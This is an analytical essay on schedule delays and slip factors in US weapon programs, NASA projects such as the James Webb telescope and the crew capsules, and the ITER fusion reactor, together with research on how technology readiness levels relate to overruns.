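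The latest version of the Navy's Arleigh Burke destroyer was running up to 55 months late, compared with 41 months a year earlier. A ship whose delay grows by 14 months in about a year is no closer to delivery than when the year began. Breaking Defense put the delay to the destroyer's initial operational capability at roughly three years.

An unchanged completion date early in a program is weak evidence that the program is on schedule. Hastings and colleagues cite a general finding by cost analysts that large overruns begin to appear in estimates once about 30% of the planned schedule has passed, which is three years into a ten-year plan. Programs that admit one delay usually admit more later. GAO attributes part of the problem to the budget process, which requires the Pentagon to secure long-term funding before it fully understands what a program will need.

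A military service may also declare IOC before everything the original plan required is in place. The Air Force declared that the KC-46A refuelling aircraft had reached IOC in October 2024. In its 2026 review, GAO reported that Boeing had still not delivered all the required equipment, including nine certified sets of wing refuelling pods.

### Cancelled programs

Officials from three programs told GAO during its 2026 review that the Pentagon had terminated their programs or was about to. The Army ended the M-10 Booker, an armoured combat vehicle, after more than seven years of development. The Navy cut the Constellation class of frigates from 20 ships to two after more than five years, and was still reviewing whether those two would be useful. GAO attributes all three terminations to long delays and development problems that the programs could not overcome.

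The third was OCX, a ground system for controlling GPS satellites. GAO's July assessment lists the decision on OCX as pending in March 2026, but the Pentagon's top acquisition official cancelled the program on 17 April, according to U.S. Space Force's *USSF terminates program for the Global Positioning System Next Generation Operational Control* (2026). GAO puts the cost at more than $7 billion over more than 13 years. The Space Force will upgrade the old ground system instead, and some of the most advanced functions of GPS satellites already in orbit will still not be fully usable.

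Breaking Defense's *Space Force kills OCX GPS ground control system, citing insurmountable challenges* (2026) reports that OCX was first supposed to be ready in 2016. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Pentagon Cancels $6B GPS Ground System Contract* reports that the project began about 15 years before it was cancelled. OCX had therefore taken roughly three times its planned duration without entering service. RTX, the parent company of the contractor Raytheon, replied that Raytheon had delivered the system in 2025. The Space Force evidently still could not use it, which is a reason to measure delay to first use rather than to delivery.

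As at NASA, the average duration falls when a slow program leaves the portfolio, even if no other program speeds up. If one of the 17 unfinished programs in GAO's data were expected to take 200 months and the Pentagon cancelled it, the average expected duration would fall from 149 months to 146.

The effect on forecasts is more serious. Hastings and colleagues left out 41 programs that they considered reorganized or cancelled before IOC. If none of those ever delivered, only 93 of 134 programs did, or 69%. The median slip factor for all 134 would then equal roughly the 72nd percentile of the finished programs, and there would be no P80 because fewer than 80% of the programs reached IOC. This calculation is pessimistic because some of the reorganized programs probably delivered weapons under another name. Even so, a forecaster should estimate the chance of cancellation separately, because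 an uplift can only account for delay.

### Rapid pathways

Congress created a faster route, the *middle tier of acquisition*, for prototypes and weapons that the military can complete within five years. Dwyer doubted in 2020 that it would suit major programs, because such programs had taken 6.9 years on average and, among the main types of weapon, only vehicles had typically met the five-year limit. The Pentagon has still used the route more and more. GAO's 2026 review covers 23 of the most expensive programs using it, with planned spending of at least $49 billion.

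The best result so far is the F-15EX, a new version of a fighter already in service, which went from the start of its rapid program to full-rate production within five years. But of the four programs that have entered the route since 2018 to field a weapon rather than build a prototype, only one has fully moved into production. GAO mainly blames immature technology, which 18 of 40 programs had when they entered the route. Shelby Oakley, who directs GAO's work on weapons, told Defense News that this was why the military was not getting new weapons any faster, according to Army Times.

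A program can finish its rapid phase within five years without producing a usable weapon, so counting the programs that do can overstate the route's success. A Navy program for an air-launched anti-ship missile ended its rapid phase earlier than planned and delivered nothing. Carson reports that in GAO's 2025 review, six of the 15 rapid programs that planned to reach initial operational capability (IOC) expected several more years of development after the rapid phase.

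The five-year period can also start late. The Army placed the XM30, an infantry combat vehicle, on the rapid route in 2018, but the Pentagon counts its five years from 2021, when the program first committed funds. Under that rule, the XM30 could take eight years from 2018 and still be on time.

GAO's evidence contradicts the claim that the rapid route has eliminated delays, but it does not show that these programs would have been quicker on the traditional route. Nobody has yet published slip factors that compare the two routes fairly. The rapid route's speed is better measured from the start of the rapid phase to the first usable weapon. By that measure, the Air Force's program to put new engines on the B-52 bomber, which began on the rapid route, is now expected to take 14 years.

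## Delays in government science programs: NASA and ITER

NASA's delays are unusually well documented because GAO has reviewed its largest projects every year since 2009. GAO's July 2026 review covers 18 projects in development, the phase in which NASA builds and tests hardware against an approved baseline. Together, these projects were 14 years behind their original baselines, an average of about nine months each.

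Hardly any of them were close to that average. Five projects account for all of the delay, and one finished early:

| Project | Original date | Latest date | Delay in years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solar electric thrusters for deep space | Dec 2024 | Jan 2029 | 4.1 |
| X-59 | Jan 2022 | Oct 2025 | 3.8 |
| Orion crew capsule | Apr 2023 | Apr 2026 | 3.0 |
| NISAR, a radar satellite built with India | Sept 2022 | July 2025 | 2.8 |
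| Roman space telescope | Oct 2026 | May 2027 | 0.6 |
| IMAP, a solar wind probe | Dec 2025 | Sept 2025 | −0.3 |
| 12 other projects | – | – | 0 |

None of the 12 projects without a delay had been completed, so the median delay of zero doesn't show that the typical NASA project runs on time. NASA had cancelled two of them, a test of hybrid-electric aircraft engines and the Block 1B rocket upgrade. It had also stopped building a launch tower for that rocket, announced a pause for the planned lunar-orbit space station Gateway, and begun reviewing the schedule of the lander that is supposed to take astronauts to the Moon. Two more had received their baselines only between February and April 2026. The other five have baseline launch dates between November 2027 and July 2029.

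Some of the projects with no recorded delay would probably have reported one later. Gateway's own documents indicated that it would miss its baseline by more than six months. SpaceX was more than a year behind its original schedule for several key events in the lander project, including an uncrewed landing, but the baseline date of February 2028 had not changed. As with weapon programs, the interim milestones gave an earlier warning of delay than the official completion date.

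Four of the 18 projects completed development during GAO's review. IMAP launched three months early, and the other three were between 2.8 and 3.8 years late. Four projects are too few to establish a typical delay, but their delays were mostly much longer than the median for all 18.

The table also overstates some delays. GAO counts Roman as 0.6 years late because NASA moved its committed launch date to May 2027 after the pandemic. But the project was aiming to launch in August 2026, two months before its original date, and had shipped the finished telescope to the launch site in June.

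The thruster project has the longest delay, yet in 2025 it delivered all three thrusters meant for flight. The project officially ends when a wear test on another thruster is finished. That test was supposed to run for 23,000 hours, but in June 2026 officials said that the spacecraft's new mission would require fewer hours of operation, so they expected to finish the test by January 2029. The project is therefore keeping to its latest date partly by doing less testing. That seems more defensible than it was in the F-22 project, because the thrusters no longer need to run as long.

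The total delay is a poor measure of whether NASA is getting faster, because it also changes when projects leave the portfolio. It rose from 13.1 years to 14 between the 2025 and 2026 reviews, although the latest estimates for the current projects improved by a month overall. The total rose because two projects that had finished a combined 12 months early left the portfolio. In 2024, GAO reported a fall from 20.9 years to 14.5, mainly because the Space Launch System rocket and its ground systems, each four years late, had left the portfolio.

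### Finished and cancelled projects

Projects that have ended are a better reference class. GAO lists 52 that it has reviewed since 2009. NASA cancelled three of them, or 6%, whereas up to 31% of the weapon programs studied by Hastings and colleagues never reached initial operational capability. For most of this period, cancellation was a fairly small risk once a NASA project was large enough for GAO to track.

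NASA has cancelled two of the 18 projects in its 2026 portfolio and stopped or paused two more, 22% in total. Most of those decisions followed a change in the plan for returning to the Moon, and projects that depend on one another are likely to be cancelled together. A forecaster who gave each project an independent 6% chance of cancellation would have underestimated the risk of losing several at once.

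A project can also count as complete and still fail. Two of the 52 projects, the climate satellite Glory and the Orbiting Carbon Observatory, launched but never reached orbit. The Orbiting Carbon Observatory counts as complete in 2009, but its replacement did not launch until 2014, so scientists who needed the data waited at least five years longer than the original launch date suggests.

GAO has published more about the costs of past NASA projects than about their delays. In 2025, it found that 30 of 53 projects in or past the final phase of development had kept their development cost overruns below 15%. Three projects connected with the return to the Moon accounted for almost half of all the overruns. Delays in the current portfolio are also concentrated in a few projects, though not necessarily the same ones. Orion accounts for 73% of the cost overruns in the 2026 portfolio but only about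 a fifth of the delay.

### Revised baselines at NASA

Four of the 18 projects had received a new baseline after running into trouble. One might hope that planners who have already been wrong once would set a more cautious date. All four have missed the new date or expect to. The X-59 had a slip factor of 2.3 against its revised plan, and GAO's dates allow the same calculation for the other three:

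| Project | Revised plan approved | Revised date | Actual or expected date | Planned months | Actual months | Slip factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Orion | Aug 2021 | May 2024 | Apr 2026 | 33 | 56 | 1.7 |
| NISAR | Aug 2022 | Oct 2024 | July 2025 | 26 | 35 | 1.3 |
| Thrusters | Mar 2022 | Oct 2028 | Jan 2029 | 79 | 82 | 1.04 (provisional) |

NASA had approved Orion's original baseline in September 2015. Measured from then, the capsule took 127 months instead of the planned 91, a slip factor of 1.4. The revised plan was therefore less accurate than the original in proportion to its length, as with the X-59. This may be partly because the easier work was already done by 2021. The remaining work included final assembly, testing and preparing a crewed flight, where a single fault can delay everything else.

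The last delay to the NISAR satellite happened mainly because an Indian rocket failed on another mission, and investigators had to rule out the same fault in the rocket that would carry NISAR. A plan based only on the satellite's remaining tasks would have left out this risk, but a record of past launch dates would have included similar delays.

NASA gives new baselines mainly to projects with serious problems, so these projects are a biased sample and do not show that revised dates are generally worse than original ones. But projects usually revise their dates because they have had problems, so the bias matters less to a reader judging a revised date.

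### Promises made before the baseline

NASA sets a project's baseline only after its preliminary design, at a review called key decision point C. By then, engineers should have finished developing the new technology and know roughly what they will build. NASA does not treat earlier dates as formal commitments. This is sensible for managing projects, but GAO's figures therefore exclude any delay between the first public announcement and the baseline.

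Dragonfly, a nuclear-powered rotorcraft that will fly between sites on Saturn's largest moon, Titan, shows how much this can matter. When NASA selected the mission in June 2019, it announced a 2026 launch. In 2020 it moved the launch to 2027, and later to July 2028, largely because of budget pressure. It then approved a baseline with the July 2028 date, so GAO reports no delay.

If NASA originally meant a launch in the middle of 2026, the planned time from selection to launch was about seven years. A launch in July 2028 would make it just over nine, a slip factor of 1.3. The final figure could be higher, because the spacecraft still has to pass most of its integration and testing. In April 2026, NASA agreed to release about $216 million that headquarters had held in reserve, to help the project keep its launch date.

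The launch tower for the cancelled Block 1B rocket is a worse case. NASA awarded the contract to Bechtel in June 2019, and the company was supposed to complete final evaluations of the tower by February 2023. Before stopping the work in February 2026, NASA expected delivery between March and July 2027, a few months ahead of the September 2027 date in the later baseline. Measured from the contract award against the original schedule, the slip factor would have been 2.1 to 2.2.

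A baseline can also come very late in a project. NASA is supplying equipment for the Rosalind Franklin rover, a European mission to search for signs of life on Mars. NASA delivered one of the main instruments in June 2025 but did not approve the project's baseline until April 2026, when it also gave permission to begin final assembly and testing. The baseline review had been due ten months earlier, but NASA postponed it because the White House had proposed cancelling the project. A slip factor calculated from this baseline will not measure how well NASA predicted the time needed to build the instrument.

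GAO's total leaves out delays to projects without a baseline, even though these projects can slip by years. The asteroid mission Psyche launched a year late, partly because of staff shortages, and its problems also delayed a Venus orbiter called VERITAS by at least three years. The total excludes the VERITAS delay because that project does not yet have a baseline. For the same reason, it excludes delays to Mars Sample Return, a plan to bring rocks back from Mars. NASA was considering return dates of 2035 and later when it began closing that program down.

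These projects all slipped, but GAO has not collected first announced dates for the whole portfolio, so it would be a mistake to apply Dragonfly's slip factor or the launch tower's to every new NASA mission. GAO's figures measure how well NASA predicts a completion date once it has a preliminary design, and most announcements of a new technology come earlier than that.

### Two spacecraft for the same task

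In September 2014, NASA hired Boeing and SpaceX to develop spacecraft that could carry astronauts to the International Space Station. The two projects are unusually comparable because both companies started in the same month, worked for the same customer and had to meet the same safety standards. Each project is finished when NASA certifies the spacecraft for regular crewed missions.

| Company | Planned certification | Actual certification | Planned months | Actual months | Slip factor |
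|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SpaceX | Apr 2017 | Nov 2020 | 31 | 74 | 2.4 |
| Boeing | Aug 2017 | None by July 2026 | 35 | More than 142 | More than 4 |

In July 2026, GAO still gave Boeing's expected date as fall 2026, which would mean a slip factor of about 4.1. That date already looked doubtful. Boeing's first flight with astronauts, in 2024, had thruster failures and helium leaks, and the spacecraft returned to Earth without its crew. Investigators found several causes, including insufficient thruster testing and weak oversight of Boeing's subcontractors. NASA now wants Boeing to fly a cargo mission before certification, and that mission's launch date was under review.

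GAO leaves both contracts out of its total delay because the program never set a formal baseline. Boeing's delay alone would add about nine years to the 14-year total for the other projects.

It was hard to tell from the plans whether Boeing or SpaceX would finish first. Their planned dates were only four months apart, and Boeing had far more experience building crewed spacecraft. Boeing also received the larger contract, at $4.2 billion to SpaceX's $2.6 billion. By March 2026, SpaceX had flown 12 crewed missions for NASA, and Boeing had not yet flown a regular one. With an uplift based on past projects, NASA would have expected both companies to be late, but it could not have predicted how far apart they would finish.

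Because NASA hired two companies, it could fly astronauts after 74 months, even though one of the companies was still not ready after 142. When several teams pursue the same goal, the first success normally comes earlier than one would forecast for any single team. The right reference class therefore depends on whether the forecast is for a particular company or for whichever delivers first.

The contracts are another example of long delays without large cost overruns, at least for the customer. By 2026 the maximum value of SpaceX's contract had risen by 6% and Boeing's by 8%. Both companies had agreed to fixed prices, so they had to pay for most of their own problems. NASA is also getting less from Boeing than it ordered, because it has turned one of the six planned crewed missions into the cargo flight and cancelled two of the other five.

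### The James Webb telescope

NASA's best-known delay is that of the James Webb Space Telescope. NASA approved the project for full development in July 2008 and set a baseline launch date of June 2014, but the telescope launched on 25 December 2021. This delay of seven and a half years is almost twice the longest in the current portfolio. The work took 161 months instead of 71, a slip factor of 2.3.

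The telescope's delay is therefore extreme in years but less so in proportion to its planned schedule. Its slip factor is almost the same as those of the X-59 and SpaceX's crew capsule, and much lower than that of Boeing's. The telescope became notorious partly because it was so expensive and because the same slip factor adds many more years to a longer schedule.

A forecast made from an earlier date would have needed a similar correction. When NASA chose the telescope's main contractor in September 2002, it expected a launch in 2010, about eight years later. The telescope launched after a little over 19 years, a slip factor of roughly 2.5.

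In September 2011, after an independent review criticized the project's budget and management, NASA moved the telescope's launch date to October 2018. It kept that date until September 2017, when 85% of the planned time had passed, and then announced a delay of several months. Tears in the sunshield, loose fasteners and other faults found during final assembly and testing caused further delays, and then the pandemic slowed the work. The telescope launched 38 months after the revised date, a slip factor of 1.4 measured from 2011.

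An unchanged date can therefore be weak evidence that a project will finish on time, even late in the schedule. The date can still slip by years, because many of the parts first have to work together during final assembly.

### ITER's successive schedules

ITER is an experimental fusion reactor under construction in southern France. It is a *tokamak*, a doughnut-shaped chamber in which magnetic fields hold a *plasma*, a gas so hot that its atoms have lost their electrons. The European Union, China, India, Japan, South Korea, Russia and the United States are building it. According to ITER (2024), the main goal is to produce 500 megawatts of fusion power for 400 seconds from 50 megawatts of heating. This requires a mixture of deuterium and tritium, two heavy forms of hydrogen.

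Two milestones are useful for following ITER's schedule. *First plasma* is traditionally the first time a tokamak produces any plasma. Deuterium-tritium operation comes much later, when ITER can begin working towards its main goal.

| Plan | First operation | Deuterium-tritium operation | Years to first operation | Years to deuterium-tritium operation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2006 agreement | 2016 | – | 10 | – |
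| 2010 baseline | 2019 | 2027 | 9 | 17 |
| 2016 baseline | 2025 | 2035 | 9 | 19 |
| 2024 proposal | 2034 | 2039 | 10 | 15 |

ITER's first operation was nine or ten years away in every plan, and the official wait was no shorter 18 years after the partners signed the agreement. The wait for deuterium-tritium operation fell only from 17 years in 2010 to 15 in 2024.

The official plan also stayed in force for more than three and a half years after ITER knew that it was unrealistic. ITER now says it had been clear since October 2020 that first plasma in 2025 was no longer achievable. But ITER (2020) reported that the project's governing Council decided that November to keep the 2016 schedule while it studied the effects of the pandemic. The project did not present a replacement until June 2024.

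### Comparing the 2016 and 2024 plans

The 2024 plan gives new dates for most of the milestones in the 2016 plan. Counting from 2016 gives these slip factors:

| Milestone | 2016 plan | 2024 plan | Years later | Slip factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First operation | 2025 | 2034 | 9 | 2.0 |
| Fusion with deuterium alone | About 2035 | 2035 | About 0 | About 1.0 |
| Full magnetic energy | 2033 | 2036 | 3 | 1.18 |
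| Deuterium-tritium operation | 2035 | 2039 | 4 | 1.21 |

The two dates for first operation in this table describe different events, although newspapers could reasonably report the nine years between them as a delay. In the 2016 plan, first plasma was a brief test with ordinary hydrogen at a current of 100,000 amperes, less than 1% of ITER's design current. Slides by ITER's Alain Becoulet describe the aim as reaching "any symbolic plasma experiment" as quickly as possible. Important parts would still have been missing, including the divertor, which absorbs intense heat at the bottom of the chamber. Engineers would then have spent years completing the machine in four stages.

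The 2024 plan drops this early test. ITER will install the divertor and other protective parts first, then begin 27 months of research in 2034. Much of the assembly that the 2016 plan scheduled after first plasma now comes before first operation, so the time from first operation to full magnetic energy falls from eight years to two. A slip factor of 2.0 therefore exaggerates the delay to useful research.

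The milestones of full magnetic energy and deuterium-tritium operation are each defined in roughly the same way in both plans, so their slip factors of about 1.2 are more informative. These factors are still provisional because they compare one forecast with another. If the planned 15 years from 2024 to deuterium-tritium operation overran by 20%, that operation would begin in 2042, and its slip factor from 2016 would rise to 1.37.

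They also leave out everything that happened before 2016. The 2010 baseline scheduled deuterium-tritium operation for 2027, so a start in 2039 would take 29 years from that baseline instead of 17, a slip factor of 1.7. This figure is a better guide than the 1.21 to how far ITER's long-range plans can be trusted, because it covers more of the project's history and compares dates for the same event.

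### Why ITER fell behind

ITER attributes its delays to several causes. The pandemic closed factories, slowed shipping and made inspections harder. Some components were more difficult to make than expected because they were the first of their kind. There were also quality problems in design and manufacturing, and the project concedes that parts of its manufacturing and assembly plan were too optimistic.

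The pandemic probably explains only part of the delay. ITER already knew in October 2020, about seven months after the pandemic reached Europe, that it would miss its 2025 date, and the most visible problems after that were defects. Several sections of the vacuum vessel, the steel chamber that surrounds the plasma, were misshapen at the edges where they were to be welded together, and corrosion had damaged cooling pipes on the thermal shields. Becoulet's slides show repairs under way on several vessel sections and describe replacing the corroded pipes. ITER had lowered its first large section into place in May 2022 but had to lift it out the next year for repairs.

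ITER's size made such problems more likely. Its tokamak has almost ten times the volume and weight of the largest existing one. Its main magnets together weigh more than 6,000 tonnes when cold, compared with 370 tonnes for the current record holder, at the particle physics laboratory CERN. The partners also supply many components themselves instead of paying ITER to buy them, so a late or faulty part from one country can delay assembly of parts from all the others.

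Some of the extra time is for work that was not in the 2016 plan. ITER will now cool some of its magnets to their operating temperature and test them before installation. It will also add more heating equipment and line the chamber with tungsten instead of beryllium, because tungsten is more relevant to future power plants. These changes should reduce the risk of later failures, but they also make it impossible to say exactly how much of the four-year delay comes from poor forecasting rather than a deliberate change of plan.

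### Progress since 2024

ITER reports that it is slightly ahead of the 2024 plan so far. It measures this with a *schedule performance index*, which divides the value of the work completed by the value of the work planned up to the same date, so an index above 1.0 means the project has done more than planned. According to ITER (2025), the index was above 1.0 for both 2024 and 2025. Becoulet's slides give 0.99 for 2024, perhaps because they use data from earlier in the year. Either figure means the project was close to its schedule.

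Because the index adds up all the work, rapid progress on tasks that could have waited can offset a delay to the task that determines the completion date. At ITER, that task is installing the nine sector modules, which together form the vacuum vessel and carry some of the main magnets. The installation dates are therefore better evidence of ITER's completion date than the index is.

ITER's recent module installations are encouraging. ITER (2025) reports that it installed the first module ahead of schedule in April 2025 and the second about six weeks early in June. The second module was early by the 2024 plan, but ITER had first installed it three years before and then removed it for repairs. World Nuclear News' *In pictures* (2026) reports that the sixth module was almost six months early in July 2026. The seventh followed in late November, according to Xinhua's *세계 최대 '인공태양' 건설 '착착'...내년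 2분기 토카막 모듈 설치 완료 예정* (2026), and ITER plans to install the last two by the second quarter of 2027.

That plan looks realistic. ITER took about 19 months to install the six modules after the first, or a little over three months each. At the same pace, it would install the ninth in early June 2027.

ITER (2026) reports that at its June meeting the project's Council also praised the work under the 2024 plan, but gives no figure for the schedule index. The Council welcomed the French nuclear regulator's decision to exempt the vacuum vessel from certain rules on pressure equipment, which should save time.

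But ITER also received good reports at this stage of its previous plan. In 2017, the ITER Council confirmed that the project had met all of its approved milestones for 2016 and 2017 and was keeping strictly to the overall schedule. By 2020, first plasma in 2025 was no longer achievable. Early milestones mostly test whether a project's staff can do the work they understand best, and ITER's defects were discovered only after large components had begun to arrive.

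The 2024 plan may do better because all the main magnets are finished, ITER has found and repaired many of the defects, and the plan allows more time for testing. But the project has never cooled and operated the complete machine, and joining the modules may reveal new problems. A six-month lead is also small compared with the eight years that remained, as of mid-2026, until first operation.

The partners have been cautious about the later dates. In November 2024, the ITER Council endorsed only the "overall approach" of the new plan and asked for clearer phases, with milestones for reviewing progress (ITER, 2024). The first phase, now under way, runs to the end of 2028. Good results in this phase would make the 2034 date for first operation more credible, but the 2039 date for deuterium-tritium operation also depends on how the finished machine behaves during years of research.

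## Delay and the maturity of the technology

ITER fell behind partly because many of its components were the first of their kind. If new technology causes delay, plans should become less reliable as the work gets closer to research. Space and weapon programs are better for testing this than railways and roads, because engineers have often rated how ready the technology was when the work began. Nearly all railways and roads use technology that has worked for decades.

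The usual ratings are *technology readiness levels* (TRLs), a scale from 1 to 9 that NASA introduced in the 1970s. *Technology Readiness Levels at 40*, by Olechowski, Eppinger and Joglekar, reports that many industries now use it. At TRL 1, scientists have observed and reported basic principles, for example in a study of how a new material conducts heat. At TRL 9, the finished system has worked in real use, as SpaceX's crew capsule has on regular flights to the International Space Station.

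A technology reaches TRL 4 when its basic components work together in a laboratory, and TRL 5 when they work in more realistic conditions. TRL 6 requires a prototype that works in those conditions, and TRL 7 requires one that works where the system will operate, which for a spacecraft means in space. At TRL 8, the final version has passed its tests.

### Delays in 28 NASA programs

In *Technology Readiness Level, Schedule Risk and Slippage in Spacecraft Design*, Dubos, Saleh and Braun (2007) compared the maturity of the technology in 28 NASA programs at the start with the programs' later delays. They measured delay as the schedule overrun against the original estimate. Most of the programs were uncrewed, including Earth science missions and planetary probes.

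Maturity was harder to measure, because a spacecraft has many components at different levels. The researchers averaged the components' levels, giving expensive ones more weight, and rounded down, so a program with an average of 4.62 counts as TRL 4. They rounded down because they expected the least mature of the expensive components to delay the rest.

They then fitted a curve to the average overrun at each level:

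mean overrun = 8.29 × e^(−0.56 × TRL)

The result is a fraction, so 0.88 means 88%. Each step up the scale cuts the predicted overrun by 43%. A similar curve for the worst program at each level is 20.47 × e^(−0.57 × TRL).

| TRL at start | Observed mean overrun | Mean overrun from the curve | Worst overrun from the curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 78% | 88% | 209% |
| 5 | 57% | 50% | 118% |
| 6 | 20% | 29% | 67% |
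| 7 | 19% | 16% | 38% |
| 8 | 7% | 9% | 21% |

A five-year plan would take almost nine years with the average overrun at TRL 4, and about six with the average at TRL 7. The smooth curve doesn't show that most of this improvement comes in a jump between TRL 5 and TRL 6, when engineers move from testing components to testing a prototype.

There were only about six programs at each level, so one bad program could greatly raise a level's average. Suppose each level had exactly six and the worst overran by as much as the second curve predicts. Without that program, the average overrun would fall to about 52% at TRL 4, 45% at TRL 5 and 11% at TRL 6. This would remove most of the gap between TRL 4 and TRL 5 but not the one between TRL 5 and TRL 6.

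At every maturity level, at least one program finished almost exactly on time, so low maturity did not guarantee a delay. The researchers were surprised to find such programs at TRL 4 and 5. They suspected that the original plans for these programs included generous reserves, but they had no data to check this.

Dubos and colleagues also calculated how much a program should extend its schedule to have an 80% chance of finishing within it. For TRL 6 they got 43%, which is probably too low. They assumed that delays follow a bell curve and estimated its standard deviation by dividing the range of overruns by four. For samples of about six, statisticians would normally divide by about 2.5, which raises the 43% to roughly 51%.

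### Objections to the curve

The researchers reported an R² of 0.94, which means that their curve accounts for 94% of the variation among the five averages in the table, not among the 28 programs. Fitting the same type of curve to the five averages also gives 0.94.

Conrow's *Technology Readiness Levels and Space Program Schedule Change* (2011) re-examined the NASA data and disputed the result. According to El-Khoury and Kenley's *An Assumptions-Based Framework for TRL-Based Cost and Schedule Models* (2014), Conrow's own regression gave an R² of only 0.26. By that figure, maturity accounts for about a quarter of the variation in delay.

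These results are compatible, because the average delay can fall steadily as maturity rises even if programs at the same level have enormously different delays. Someone who owns many projects can therefore learn more from the curve than someone waiting for a single spacecraft.

In earlier work, Conrow had also argued that R² should be corrected for the small number of data points, and he got 0.52 and 0.02 when he repeated the calculations. The correction alone would lower 0.94 only to about 0.92, so he must have changed something else.

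Conrow also objected to doing any arithmetic with TRLs. The levels are in order, like the letters A to I, but nothing in their definitions makes the step from 4 to 5 equal to the step from 7 to 8, so an average of them has no clear meaning. He asked experts to compare the levels in pairs and converted their answers into a new scale, on which the steps near the top are much larger than those near the bottom. But El-Khoury and Kenley doubt that experts can say how many times more mature one level is than another, and they suggest treating each level as a separate category. A forecaster can do this by using the observed averages in the table instead of the curve.

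Weighting by cost can also hide an immature component that is essential to the project. A spacecraft might have 90% of its cost in components at TRL 8 and 10% in a single sensor at TRL 3 that it can't fly without. Its average would be 7.5, which counts as TRL 7, and the curve would predict an overrun of 16%. Dubos and colleagues assumed that cheap components are either unimportant or already mature, which may often be true but isn't in this example. The lowest TRL among the essential components would be a better warning.

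Conrow's most important objection, in my reading of the dispute's practical stakes,

 is that a TRL records what engineers have already achieved and not how hard the remaining steps are. One technology at TRL 6 may still need years of expensive work, while another at TRL 2 may need only routine engineering. Kamp and Malalla (2019), in *System Maturity Estimation During Program Execution*, accept this point too.

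Some months before Conrow's article appeared, Dubos (2011) conceded in *Stochastic Modeling of Responsiveness, Schedule Risk and Obsolescence of Space Systems* that TRLs are meaningful for a single instrument or subsystem but not for a whole spacecraft. He also listed other likely causes of delay, including complexity, late funding, added requirements and the program manager's experience.

Dubos and Saleh, in *Spacecraft Technology Portfolio*, gave each instrument its own technology readiness level and simulated the development of the whole spacecraft. In the simulations, spacecraft with less mature instruments, or more of them, were delivered later and had riskier schedules. The number of instruments matters because the spacecraft has to wait for the slowest one. If each of five instruments has an independent 80% chance of being ready on time, the chance that all five are ready is only 33%.

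### Technology below TRL 4

None of the 28 programs started below TRL 4, so the data can't settle how late such programs run. Dubos extended the curve upwards to TRL 9, where it gives an overrun of about 5%, but not downwards. Extending it downwards produces very large numbers, and they depend almost entirely on the choice of curve. A straight line fits the five observed averages nearly as well, with an R² of 0.90, but gives very different results at the lowest levels:

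| TRL at start | Overrun from the published curve | Overrun from a straight line |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 155% | 90% |
| 2 | 270% | 108% |
| 1 | 474% | 126% |

At TRL 1, a five-year plan would take about 29 years according to the curve and 11 according to the line, but neither figure is reliable. At TRL 3, the two estimates are closer. It seems reasonable to expect an average overrun there of at least the 78% observed at TRL 4, but the data do not support a more precise estimate.

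There is some evidence on how long early technologies take to mature, though not on how late they are. El-Khoury and Kenley analysed 19 aeronautical technologies that NASA had followed from TRL 1. Up to TRL 5, the standard deviation of the time remaining until TRL 9 was more than ten years. At TRL 6, it was 5.6 years.

That sharp drop is mostly due to one technology, the tiltrotor used in the V-22 Osprey, which took 22 years to move from TRL 5 to TRL 6. Without it, the standard deviation at TRL 5 would be well below ten years. The sample also leaves out every technology that failed to reach TRL 6, and it relies on dates that NASA staff recalled in interviews.

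In the same data, technologies that moved quickly through one of the first few levels tended to move quickly through the next ones, but their early speed was almost unrelated to the time they needed for the steps after TRL 6. El-Khoury and Kenley suggest that this is because the work passes from a research laboratory to the people who build the operational system. The finding is tentative because only 12 technologies had complete data, but it is a reason not to assume that a technology that advances quickly in the laboratory will also be finished quickly.

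### Weapons begun with immature technology

GAO has warned for decades against starting a weapon program before its technology is ready. It considers a technology mature at TRL 7, but accepts TRL 6 for satellites because testing in space is difficult. By this standard, 18 of the 40 programs that entered the US military's rapid pathway between 2018 and 2025 began with immature technology, some of it at TRL 3 or 4.

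Nine of these programs that began with several immature technologies made limited progress in maturing them. Of eight programs still on the pathway, seven had technology that needed further development before the military could use it. At least two programs with immature technology, both for hypersonic missiles, have delayed leaving the pathway by a year or more.

GAO contrasts them with the F-15EX fighter, the pathway's best result so far, whose critical technologies were all at TRL 7 or higher at the start. The comparison isn't very strong evidence, because the F-15EX also began with a proven design and experienced suppliers. A forecaster can't work out from counts and individual cases like these how many months an immature technology adds.

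The other 22 programs may not have begun with mature technology either. Since 2018, 11 programs have entered the pathway without identifying their critical technologies. The XM30 combat vehicle program identified its critical technologies only about seven years after entering, and the Army then rated several of them as immature. A forecaster should therefore treat a missing rating as a warning sign.

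A 2015 statistical study by Katz and colleagues found that weapons at TRL 7 or higher when full engineering began were less likely to fall behind schedule during that phase than less mature ones. The study found no such relationship for cost, according to the summary in *Exploring Performance in Science and Technology Programs* (Ritschel, Drylie and colleagues, 2021).

Kamp and Malalla write that the schedules of major weapons can grow by more than 25% when programs use immature systems. They also cite GAO's 2013 finding that the average delay for major weapons was 27 months, or 37%. An overrun of 25% would therefore have been better than average, which makes their figure less informative than it sounds.

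GAO recommends that the Pentagon either start rapid programs with mature technology or develop the immature parts separately, and the Pentagon has agreed. Successful companies often leave an immature feature out of the first version and add it later. This makes the first date easier to meet, but someone who needs the missing feature has to wait for a later version.

### Programs in a research laboratory

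The Air Force Research Laboratory develops technology before it enters a weapon program, so its work is closer to research than most of the projects with measured delays. Ritschel and colleagues studied 43 of its programs, which had a median contract value of about $1 million. The median schedule overrun was 33%. The mean was 63%, roughly twice the mean for major weapon programs.

The true figures may be worse. The researchers started with 165 programs and removed 48 that had spent less than 92.5% of their contract value. They needed nearly complete programs to measure final results, but this rule probably removed many slow or abandoned ones. Most of the other exclusions were for missing cost details, which need not bias the delays in either direction.

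In this sample, the link between maturity and delay is weak. Programs whose last reported level was TRL 6 or higher were less likely to have any delay, but that rating came late in the program. A program that runs smoothly is more likely to reach TRL 6, so the lack of delay may explain the high rating rather than the reverse.

The result could also be a coincidence. The researchers ran 77 tests of TRLs against delay, cost growth and contract size. Five valid tests passed the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance, and about four would pass by chance on average. Only one of the five concerned delay, and none showed that programs at TRL 1 to 3 ran later than the rest.

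Some delays in a research laboratory may be a sign of success. Aerospace programs were more likely than those on human performance to advance to a higher TRL, and more likely to overrun by more than 33%. Ritschel and colleagues suggest this is because managers give more time and money to work that is going well, and may cancel the rest early. A slip factor counts an extension to promising work the same as a failure to finish on time.

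### Designs that grow

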